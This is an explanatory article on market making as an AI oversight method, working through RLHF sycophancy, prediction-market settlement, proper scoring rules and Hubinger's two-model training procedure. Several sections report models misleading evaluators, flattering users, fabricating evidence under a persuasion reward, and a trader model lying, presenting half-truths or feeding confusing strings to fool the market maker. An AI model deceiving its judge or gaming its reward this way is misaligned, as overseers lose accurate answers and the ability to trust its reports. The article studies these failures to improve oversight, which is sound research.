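# Market making as an oversight mechanism for AI: settlement payoffs, theory and evidence

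## Background: overseeing answers that are hard to check, and paying for accurate predictions

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check. Market making is a proposed way to oversee such systems. It trains one model to predict what a human judge will believe about a question after hearing the arguments, and rewards a second model for arguments that change the prediction. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed it in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. He took the idea from prediction markets, where people bet on uncertain events and collect their money once somebody has established what happened.

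### The oversight problem

Developers of language models rely on human judgement late in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements, then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this method depends on people being able to judge the outputs. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

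*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a developer who trains a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and give a yes-or-no answer on whether the company broke each law on a list. To reward correct answers, a supervisor has to know which ones are correct, and finding out by hand means doing the reading that the model was meant to save.

A supervisor who can't easily check answers rewards what looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the correctness of an answer, the rating given by a person with limited time, and the score used in training, which comes from an automatic stand-in for that person. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the two are correlated.

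Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when they do not. Suppose that a user's message contains a false belief, and that the model can either go along with it or correct it. The standard training objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model, and its ideal solution reweights every possible answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

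Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Training makes agreement more common if and only if the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than its other answers. Suppose a model agrees half the time, and the raters' preferences give agreement one more point of reward than correction. After training, the model agrees 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 88 per cent with β = 2. A model that originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time at β = 1. Agreement can increase in this way even if the model has no intent to deceive, provided the ratings favour it.

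Something like this happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Its automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, though a few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

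Those clicks came from ordinary users, and the evidence on paid raters is weaker than it first seemed. Wen and colleagues trained two small models with RLHF, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had no findable answer, and that the reward model was never given the story. When they fixed this in one of the settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They agree that training on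 human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that this experiment shows how much the incentive affects an ordinary training run.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) deliberately left correctness out of the reward. Using records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, they trained a small language model to act as a prosecutor, with three turns to persuade a juror, also a language model, to convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was fairly easy to spot. Against a juror that started at 10 per cent, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so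 honest persuasion could also earn reward, but the reward did nothing to favour it. The exact numbers call for caution because the juror was not a person and the same model also audited the fabrications. The result is still the most relevant warning of the group, because Hubinger's second model receives a similar reward for shifting a belief.

The best-known response to the oversight problem is *AI debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and the model that convinces the judge wins. The hope is that a model that lies will lose, because its opponent can find and expose the lie.

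In consultancy, unlike in debate, a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question only that model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making as another protocol alongside debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress with these protocols in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

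### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on an uncertain event. For example, a contract might pay 1 dollar if a claim proves true and nothing if it proves false. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) explains that a trader who gives the claim a probability of p should buy the contract when it costs less than p dollars and sell it when it costs more. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 75 per cent expects to make 15 cents on each contract bought, and one who thinks it is 45 per cent expects to make the same on each contract sold. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so each trader moves the price towards their own estimate. People read a price of 60 cents as a collective probability of 60 per cent.

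When few people are trading in a market, newcomers find nobody to trade with and leave, which shrinks the market further. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this with an automated *market maker*, an algorithm that always quotes a price, buys or sells at that price, and adjusts it according to the trades so far. Whoever runs the algorithm may lose money to well-informed traders, but Hanson's design caps the loss.

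*Settlement* means deciding the answer that determines what traders are paid. (*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, calls this step "resolution" and uses "settlement" for what it triggers.) Platforms do this differently. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), an internal team at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, checks the outcome against sources that the contract specifies in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, lets outside participants propose the outcome and put down a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody objects within a set period. Otherwise, holders of a token called UMA decide the outcome by vote.

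Contracts must be settled according to their written terms. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, stress that the text of a contract defines what people are trading. Among 529,408 Polymarket markets with a visible dispute record, they found formal challenges in 1,634 (0.31 per cent), which carried 8.6 per cent of the group's trading volume. After adjustment for other features, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source for the answer as for those tied to a mechanical data feed.

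The 0.31 per cent figure counts challenges, so it is not an error rate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges in their own data arose because somebody had proposed an outcome before the specified time, a routine fault that a vote can correct. The figure also excludes wrong settlements that nobody challenged.

### Two things called market making

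Hubinger borrowed the vocabulary of these markets for a training scheme that involves no money. The terms refer to different components in that scheme.

| | Prediction market with an automated market maker | Hubinger's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | A formula that adjusts the price after each trade | A trained model that states a probability |
| Trader | A person or program that buys and sells | A second model that supplies arguments |
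| Price | What the contract costs now | The probability that the first model states now |
| Settlement | An operator, a data feed or a vote fixes the outcome | The judge states a final belief |

All the information in the prices set by Hanson's formula comes from traders. In Hubinger's procedure, however, the market maker is itself the forecaster. When training ends, the developer discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

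The traders also profit differently. Someone who bets on an election normally cannot change the result, and profits from knowing more than others do. Hubinger's trader profits by changing what the judge will think, and the market settles on the judge's opinion. This would count as cheating in most markets, but Hubinger bases the design on it. He imagines a market whose traders can influence the event they are betting on, and reasons that if the price still stays stable, it must already reflect everything they could do. In his design, traders influence the event by giving the judge arguments, so a stable price estimates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that might have made a difference.

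### Predicting the settlement and predicting the truth

In both arrangements the payoff depends on the settlement and on nothing else. Let T be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let S be 1 if the settlement comes out as Yes and 0 if it comes out as No. The contract pays S dollars, so its expected value to a trader is the probability that S = 1:

P(S = 1) = P(S = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) + P(S = 1 | T = 0) × P(T = 0)

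If settlement never errs, the first conditional probability is 1, the other is 0, and the contract is worth exactly the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a trader is 98 per cent sure that a claim is false, but thinks that a false claim of this kind has a 30 per cent chance of settling as Yes, while a true one certainly would. The contract is worth 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30, or about 31 cents. At a price of 20 cents the trader should buy, which pushes up the price of a claim that the trader thinks is almost certainly false. The trade is an honest and accurate forecast of S.

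This has cost people money. In March 2025, a Polymarket market with about 7 million dollars in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed Yes although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, someone else challenged the proposal, and the process still accepted Yes. Traders who had read the news correctly and held No to the end lost. Liu and colleagues point out that when a vote is final, the winning vote is by definition the correct outcome, and the system has no separate check against the facts.

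A settlement can also differ from what happened even when nobody has made an error of judgement. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's format allowed only one.

Such cases appear to be rare for news and sport, because anyone can look up what happened. The same payoff is riskier in oversight, which is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot look up. In the example of the company's records, a market maker that foresees the judge wrongly concluding that the company broke a law earns the most by putting a high probability on the violation. Even a settlement that matches the truth covers only the question asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes this point about debate, where a model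 can win with true claims and still choose and order them to steer the judge's view of some other matter.

Hubinger grants that his procedure could converge to a point where false arguments convince the judge better than true ones. He hopes that letting the trader cross-examine earlier versions of itself would make this less likely. One commenter on his post liked the simplicity of looking for the point where the human stops changing their mind, but repeated the worry of another commenter, Ofer, that the answer may not be correct at that point.

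## How a settlement payoff rewards an honest report

A forecaster states a probability, settlement later fixes the answer, and a formula turns the two into a payment. Some obvious formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the payment in dollars is simply the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so that a report of 0.7 earns 70 cents on a Yes and 30 cents on a No. A forecaster who thinks the probability of Yes is 0.8, and who reports r, expects to earn

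0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

The forecaster's expected payoff keeps growing until r reaches 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of Yes. The same is true of anyone else who thinks Yes is more likely than No, so whoever pays for the forecasts can't tell a belief of 0.51 from a belief of 0.99.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is any formula that assigns a payment or a score to a probability report once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's real probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the average score of a report P when the forecaster's real belief is Q. A proper rule satisfies

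S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and a strictly proper one allows equality only when P = Q.

The idea of rewarding honest reports came from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. Under his rule, the penalty is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In 1956, McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general condition a rule must meet to reward honest reports.

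Prediction markets mostly use the logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. For a forecaster who believes p and reports r, the expected score is

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

To find the best report, take the slope of this expression as r changes:

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r))

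The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score has its only maximum where the report equals the belief, r = p. Multiplying the score by a positive number b, or adding a constant, does not change where the maximum is.

A graph also shows this for all the usual proper rules. For the log score, an honest forecaster's expected score at belief p is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a convex curve that is lowest at p = 1/2. The expected score from a fixed report r, plotted against belief, is a straight line that touches the curve at p = r and lies below it everywhere else. Anyone whose belief is not r therefore lowers their expected score by reporting r, and the loss is the gap between the line and the curve at their belief. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, the strictly proper rules are exactly those that come from a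 strictly convex curve in this way.

A forecaster's best report is thus the same under Brier's rule and the log score, but the two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. Brier's penalty never exceeds 1. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.99 to something that doesn't happen scores about −4.6, one who gives 0.999 scores about −6.9, and one who claims certainty scores minus infinity.

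### From a scoring rule to a market price

A scoring rule pays one forecaster, so if ten people report different numbers, somebody still has to combine them. An ordinary betting market produces a single number, but it needs people who are willing to bet against each other. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) joins the two in a *market scoring rule*, which keeps one current report that anybody may replace at any time. Whoever replaces it receives, after settlement, the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Since the newcomer can't change the old report, they maximise their payoff by maximising the score of the new one, and the best way to do that is still to report honestly, for the same reason as before. The sponsor owes only the difference between the last score and the first, however many people took part.

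With the log score, this becomes the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, or LMSR. Traders don't have to think about scores, because the same payments result from buying and selling contracts. Let y be the number of Yes contracts that traders hold and n the number of No contracts. The market maker keeps a running total, the cost function:

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of a Yes contract is the rate at which C grows as y grows:

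price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The parameter b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price, and also how much the sponsor can lose.

To get from contracts back to scores, take the logarithm of the price formula, which gives b ln(price) = y − C. A trader who buys Yes contracts collects the increase in y if the market settles as Yes, and has already paid the increase in C. The profit is one minus the other:

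profit if Yes = b ln(new price / old price)

and by the same reasoning

profit if No = b ln((1 − new price) / (1 − old price))

These are differences between two log scores, multiplied by b. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the LMSR as the standard choice for prediction markets at the time, with Yahoo! and Microsoft among its users.

### An honest report and an exaggerated one

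Take b = 100 and a market that nobody has traded in yet, so that y and n are both zero and the price is 0.5. A trader arrives who thinks the probability of Yes is 0.8. To bring the price to 0.8, the trader needs e^(y/100) to equal 4, which means buying 100 ln 4, or about 138.6, Yes contracts. They cost 100 ln 2.5, or about 91.6 dollars. If the market settles as Yes, the contracts pay 138.6 dollars and the profit is 47.0. If it settles as No, they pay nothing and the trader loses the 91.6. The expected profit is

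0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 ≈ 19.3 dollars

The table compares this with what the same trader would expect from stopping at other prices.

| Price after the trade | Yes contracts bought | Cost, lost if No | Profit if Yes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no trade) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 61.9 | 35.7 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.95 | 294.4 | 230.3 | 64.2 | 5.3 |
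| 0.99 | 459.5 | 391.2 | 68.3 | −23.6 |

Raising the price from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 17 dollars to the profit if the trader is right and 139 dollars to the loss if the trader is wrong. The trader would also stop at 80 cents under the ordinary rule for buying contracts. Each purchase raises the price, starting from 50 cents, and above 80 cents the next contract costs more than it is worth to this trader.

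### What the trader earns for knowing more

If the trader reports honestly, the new price is the belief p. Write p₀ for the old price. The expected profit is then

b × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The expression in square brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the belief from the old price. It measures how much worse the old price's average log score would be than that of the trader's probability, if the trader's probability is right. In the example it is 0.193, which multiplied by 100 gives the 19.3 dollars. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) describes this as a well-known property of the LMSR.

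The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, as *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) notes in its proof that honesty maximises expected profit. So a trader who agrees with the price has nothing to gain, and one who disagrees in either direction expects a profit. The size of the divergence depends on which probability is the belief: a trader who believes 0.5 and finds the price at 0.8 expects 22.3 dollars, compared with 19.3 if the belief and price are swapped. The divergence also determines what the sponsor pays for information. According to *LOPMM* (2026), a recent market-maker design that builds on the LMSR, the operator's average loss is b times the divergence of the closing price from the opening price, if the closing price gives the right odds.

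The formula also gives the reward for research. A trader who could find out for certain how the question will settle could push the price almost to 1 or almost to 0, and would earn close to 100 ln 2, or 69.3 dollars, either way. That is 50 dollars more than they expect with a belief of 0.8, so they could justify spending up to 50 dollars to find out. This reward matters at least as much for oversight as the reward for honesty, since the supervisor wants the model to do the research.

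However, correcting a small error in the price earns very little. A trader who believes the probability is 0.52 and finds the price at 0.50 expects to earn 8 cents by correcting it. The honest report has the highest expected payoff, but a trader who believes the probability is 0.80 and reports 0.82 gives up only 13 cents of an expected $19.27.

### What the proof assumes

The argument so far depends on several conditions, and each protects a different part of the conclusion.

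- Settlement has to be correct. If it is unreliable, the trader still does best by reporting the probability that the market will settle as Yes, but the price no longer estimates whether the claim is true, as with the false claim that was worth 31 cents.
- The trader must have no influence over the settlement. Someone who can force a Yes earns the same 69.3 dollars as someone who has found out that the answer is Yes, so the payoff rewards deciding the answer as much as discovering it. The final report may still be an honest forecast of the settlement, but the settlement is no longer an independent check. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, analyse a market that settles on evidence the traders themselves submit. A trader there has no single belief about the settlement, because the probability depends on which evidence the trader decides to hand over.
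- The trader has to be *risk-neutral*, which means caring only about average profit. A cautious trader still moves the price in the right direction but stops early. For example, a trader who has 100 dollars, believes 0.8 and values every doubling of wealth equally would stop at about 0.66. Lack of money has a similar effect, because Hanson requires traders to show that they can cover their losses. A risk-neutral trader with only 50 dollars has to stop at 0.70. In either case, a reader who takes the price for the trader's belief will underestimate it.
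- The trader must have no outside stake that changes what the report is worth. Suppose that a trader who believes 0.8 receives 50 cents from somebody else for every percentage point on the final price. The best report becomes 0.86, which gives up about 1.35 dollars of expected market profit to gain 3 dollars outside. A stake in the event itself is less of a problem. If a risk-neutral trader has a fixed side bet on Yes, the bet pays the same whatever they report, and the honest report remains best. It stops being best if money is worth more to the trader in one outcome than in the other. When a dollar is worth twice as much after a Yes, the trader who believes 0.8 should report 0.89.
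- The trader has to report only once, or at least ignore any later trades. Otherwise, as Chen and Pennock point out, it can pay to mislead the other traders first and profit from correcting their mistakes afterwards. The best report at a given moment may then be a false one.

Risk aversion is a problem because people are paid in money. A known remedy, mentioned in Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, is to pay them in tickets for a lottery with a very large prize. Each ticket adds the same chance of winning the same prize, so even a cautious person wants to maximize the expected number of tickets. Risk aversion should matter less for trained models, because reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward. No comparable remedy removes a participant's stake in the price, and the sponsor may not even know that the stake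 exists.

### Applying the result to trained models

Hubinger's market maker is in much the same position as a forecaster under a scoring rule. The judge's final belief serves as the settlement, and it is usually a number such as 0.7 rather than Yes or No. In Hanson's 2003 paper, a market can settle on such a fraction, so that a Yes contract pays 70 cents and a No contract 30 cents. The best report is then the final value the forecaster expects on average. If the market maker thinks the judge is equally likely to end at 0.5 or 0.9, it should report 0.7.

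The proof gives no such assurance about Hubinger's trader, which supplies arguments rather than a probability. Even for the market maker, it only establishes which report would score best. A person who understands the scoring rule can work out that an honest report is best, but a model doesn't need to understand the rule, because training adjusts it towards whatever scored well on past questions. Statisticians have a version of the theorem for this situation. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that fitting a model by the log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way to estimate probabilities from data. With enough examples, and a model flexible enough to represent the right answer, the fitted probability approaches the actual frequency with which questions of that description settle as Yes. Under these conditions, the argument doesn't require any claim about what the model believes.

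Actual training does not fully meet these conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules that agree about the perfect forecast can push an estimate in different directions when data are limited, and can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even when data are unlimited. The choice between Brier's rule and the log score therefore matters for a real model, though not for the ideal forecaster.

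Training also has to detect small differences in average payoff despite large random variation. In the worked example, a report of 0.82 earns 13 cents less on average than a report of 0.80. On a single question, it earns 2.5 dollars more if the answer is Yes and 10.5 dollars less if it is No. The average difference would be as large as its standard error only after roughly 1,600 independent questions of this kind. Training can therefore correct a large exaggeration much more easily than a slight one.

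A model may also have learned a habit that scored well on the training questions but fails on others, such as giving high probabilities to confidently worded claims. The payoff penalises this habit only on questions where training exposes it. Some AI traders have had no training on the payoff at all. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), each agent starts with 1,000 pounds and trades in an LMSR market. The paper defines the "myopically optimal price" as the price at which a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round would stop trading. The formulas give that price exactly once the trader's belief is known, but finding out whether an AI agent trades up to it requires an experiment.

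## The training procedure: one model sets the price, another argues against it

Hubinger's procedure needs two language models, a judge and a large supply of questions. *AI safety via market making* first sets out the simplest version, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. Training on one question goes as follows.

1. The market maker reads the question and states a price, which is its prediction of the probability that the judge will give to Yes at the end.
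2. The trader reads the question and writes an argument meant to change that price as much as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and states a new price.
4. The trader adds another argument and the market maker revises again. This continues until the price stops moving or the models have used up a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads the question and all the arguments, and states a probability of Yes.
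6. Training adjusts the market maker towards prices closer to the judge's answer, and the trader towards arguments that move the price further.

After training on many questions, the developer deploys the market maker alone. A user who asks a question gets the opening price from step 1, without anyone producing arguments. Hubinger sees little use for the trader at that point, because it spent training looking for whatever the market maker had not yet taken into account, and that changes with every update.

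The judge is needed only once per question, because the market maker's price stands in for the judge's reaction to each argument. This matters if the judge is a person whose time is expensive.

Hubinger originally showed the trader only the current price. He later gave it access to the market maker, so that it could ask the market maker other questions and quote the answers in its arguments. In the comments under his post, he illustrates this with a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Checking the total directly would take an argument as long as the list. The trader can instead quote the market maker's totals for the two halves, which the judge adds together. This works if the market maker is already right about shorter lists. A commenter objected that early in training it will often be wrong about them, so the judge would rely on wrong answers and the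 models would learn from the judge's resulting answer.

### The two losses

A *loss* is a number that training tries to make small. Write pₜ for the price at step t and h for the judge's final belief. The market maker's loss at each step is the *cross-entropy* between the two:

market maker's loss = −h ln pₜ − (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)

This loss is the negative log score for a question that settles at the fraction h, so it is lowest when the price equals the judge's final belief. Every step uses the same h, so a bad opening price increases the market maker's loss even if it corrects the price by the end. This pushes the market maker to anticipate arguments it has not read yet.

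The trader's loss is the change in price that its argument causes, with a minus sign:

trader's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

An argument that moves the price from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1 has a loss of −0.2, which is a reward of 0.2. The trader has no fixed side, so it may argue for Yes in one round and for No in the next.

There is no next price after the last argument, so Hubinger suggests that the developer use the judge's final belief or run the market maker once more. Running it again is for developers who want to train the trader by calculating how small changes in its output would change the price, because they can do that calculation through a neural network but not through a person.

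The judge's belief doesn't enter the trader's loss, except perhaps at the last step. The trader could therefore earn a reward with text that confuses the market maker but wouldn't change the judge's belief. Suppose such a string lifts the price from 0.2 to 0.9 and the judge still ends at 0.2. The trader gets 0.7. The market maker's loss at that step is 1.86, compared with 0.50 had it stayed at 0.2, so training pushes it hard to ignore the string next time. The procedure relies on the market maker learning to ignore such strings as fast as the trader finds them.

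### Where the trader's reward comes from

Hubinger points to an earlier proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which rewards a possible liar whenever their information changes the listener's mind. He arrived at his own version by thinking about prediction markets whose traders can influence the event they bet on.

Suppose the price of Yes is p, a trader has B dollars, and B is too small to move the price. The trader can take some action that changes the real probability of Yes to q. If q is higher than p, the trader should first spend the B dollars on Yes contracts, which buys B/p of them, and then act. Each contract is now worth q on average. If q is lower than p, the trader should buy No contracts at 1 − p each. The expected profit is

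B(q − p)/p if q is above p

B(p − q)/(1 − p) if q is below p

The trader's profit grows with the distance between q and p in either direction, so the trader looks for the action that changes the probability most. In Hubinger's procedure, that action is an argument.

He notes that the profit resembles the distance between q and p, but with a different slope on each side, and the slopes can differ greatly. At a price of 0.2, a trader with 100 dollars expects to make 150 dollars by raising the probability to 0.5, but only 25 dollars by lowering it to 0. Raising it to 0.25 would also make 25 dollars. A trader with a fixed budget therefore strongly prefers to make unlikely claims look likelier. The absolute change in price removes this preference, and corresponds to a trader who always buys a single contract, whatever it costs.

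The analogy is less exact about when the trader gets paid. Someone who holds a contract until settlement earns the difference between the purchase price and the final value. Hubinger's trader earns the difference between one price and the next, like a speculator who buys a contract, makes an announcement and sells immediately. If the market maker predicts the judge well, the next price is a good estimate of the final value and the two payments are the same on average, but they can differ greatly early in training.

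### Two facts that pull in opposite directions

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a numerical example that fits this procedure well. The probability of an event starts at 0.1, rises to 0.4 after one fact becomes known, and falls to 0.2 after a second. The first fact is a persuasive claim and the second is context that weakens it. In the case of the company's records, the event might be that the company bribed an official. The first fact might be that it paid the official's brother, and the second that the brother had worked there for years.

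They use the example to criticise a simpler scheme, in which the judge rewards each piece of information according to how useful it seems on arrival. A seller who knows both facts does best by revealing only the first, because it changes the judge's forecast more than both facts together. They measure the gain if the event occurs, which is ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the first fact alone and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for both. If the judge averages over both outcomes, using the belief held after hearing the information, the gains shrink to 0.31 and 0.04, but the first fact alone still earns more.

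Under Hubinger's losses, the same numbers work out as follows for a market maker that has had no training and simply states what the judge would believe at that moment. The trader first looks for the argument that moves the price most. The first fact alone would move it by 0.3, both facts together by 0.1, and the second fact alone by less than 0.02, according to the paper's table of probabilities. So the trader presents the first fact. Only the second fact is left for the next round, and after that the trader has nothing to add. The judge ends at 0.2.

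| Step | Arguments read so far | Price | Market maker's loss | Trader's next argument | Trader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.1 | 0.545 | First fact | 0.3 |
| 2 | First fact | 0.4 | 0.592 | Second fact | 0.2 |
| 3 | Both facts | 0.2 | 0.500 | None | 0 |

For the opening price, for example, the loss is −0.2 ln 0.1 − 0.8 ln 0.9, which is 0.461 + 0.084. The loss on this question cannot fall below 0.500 because the judge is still uncertain at the end, so the relevant figure is the excess over 0.500, which is about 0.044 at the first step and 0.092 at the second.

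Both excesses disappear if the market maker sets the price at 0.2 from the beginning. The judge's final belief lies above the opening price and below the second price, so each training update raises the opening price and lowers the second until both reach 0.2. A fully trained market maker opens at 0.2 and stays there when it reads the first fact, because it predicts that the second will follow. Its total loss over the three steps falls from 1.637 to 1.501. The trader now earns nothing from either fact, but the result assumes that it keeps presenting both. One commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that it would.

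The correction requires another round. If the developer stopped every exchange after one argument, the judge would end at 0.4, the market maker would learn to open at 0.4, and the developer could not detect the error from the losses.

The result also depends on what information the market maker has. In the table from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the first fact appears in one case out of sixteen. In a third of those cases, the second fact also appears and weakens the first, bringing the belief to 0.2. In the rest, the belief ends at 0.5. Suppose a market maker has learned these frequencies but cannot tell which kind of case it is facing. Its best opening price is the average final belief over all cases, or 0.1. After the first fact, its best price is two thirds of 0.5 plus one third of 0.2, or 0.4. It would go through the same prices as the untrained market maker in the table, and further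 training on the same information would not improve them. To open at 0.2, a market maker must already have both facts, perhaps from its original training data or from reading the records. The procedure can train a model to use the information it has when it predicts the judge, but it can't supply facts that the model has no way of finding. A market maker without those facts is still right on average.

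### Paying for improvement instead of movement

In the worked example, the trader earns more for the misleading half of the story than for the correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a reward that would reverse this, which they describe as a generalisation of market making to tasks other than forecasting. Copies of a model add information one after another, and after each addition the developer records the decision the judge would make. Once no copy has anything profitable to add, the judge uses all the information to estimate how much each addition improved the decision. Each copy receives this amount minus the cost of producing its information.

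In the two-fact example, the decision is which probability to report, and the log score measures how good that decision was. Judged from the final belief of 0.2, a report of 0.4 is worse than one of 0.1, so the first fact, which moves the report from 0.1 to 0.4, earns −0.047. The second fact moves it from 0.4 to 0.2 and earns +0.092. A copy that presents both at once earns +0.044. Hanson's market scoring rule would pay the same amounts with b = 1 and settlement at 0.2. The first copy does best by presenting both facts immediately, because if it presented only the first, it would lose money as soon as another copy added the second.

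Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a general version of this. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that nobody can profitably rebut, and the others add nothing. They also show how the scheme can fail. Suppose a true and useful claim has a misleading rebuttal that costs little to make, and answering that rebuttal costs 100 times as much as the right decision is worth. The first copy will then withhold the claim. Changing the trader's reward therefore removes the extra reward for half-truths in this example, but makes the outcome depend on how much it costs to defend the truth. It also delays every reward until the judge reaches a final belief, whereas Hubinger can reward his trader as soon as the market maker has stated the next price.

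### Answers longer than yes or no

As Hubinger says, a probability without an explanation is of limited use, especially since the market maker will certainly get some answers wrong. He therefore extends the procedure to questions that the judge answers in free text. Instead of giving a single probability, the market maker assigns one to every text the judge might write. Language models already do this, because they assign a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

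The rounds stay the same. The judge reads the arguments and writes an answer, and the market maker scores better the higher the probability it gave that answer. The trader's loss now measures how well the market maker's earlier distribution predicts its later one, so the trader does best when its argument leads to answers the market maker had given low probability. After training, the user samples from the market maker and gets the kind of answer the judge would have written after reading the arguments.

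A distribution over texts treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. An argument that led the judge to reply in French, or in bullet points, would therefore shift nearly all the probability and earn the trader a large reward without changing anyone's opinion. The market maker would have to learn these effects too, which would use up training on something the user doesn't care about.

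### Cross-examination and oversight

Nothing in the procedure described so far stops the trader from lying. Hubinger's main protection, taken from debate, is to attach to each argument a saved copy of the trader as it was when it wrote the argument. Later versions of the trader can question this copy and inspect its internal workings.

Suppose the price is 0.2 and the trader invents a document that raises it to 0.7. The next version of the trader asks the saved copy where the document came from, gets contradictory answers and reports them. If this persuades the market maker to disregard the document, the price returns to 0.2 and the next version earns 0.5 for exposing the lie. But the earlier trader keeps the 0.5 it earned by lying in its own round. The market maker's training should put an end to lying. Once the market maker has seen enough lies exposed, it predicts that an invented document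 will not change the judge's final belief, so it leaves the price at 0.2 and the trader earns nothing by lying.

Questioning the saved copy discourages lies that a later version will catch, and Hubinger only hopes that this covers all lies. It helps less in the two-fact example, where the first fact is true and there is no lie to reveal, though it may still reveal what the trader left out.

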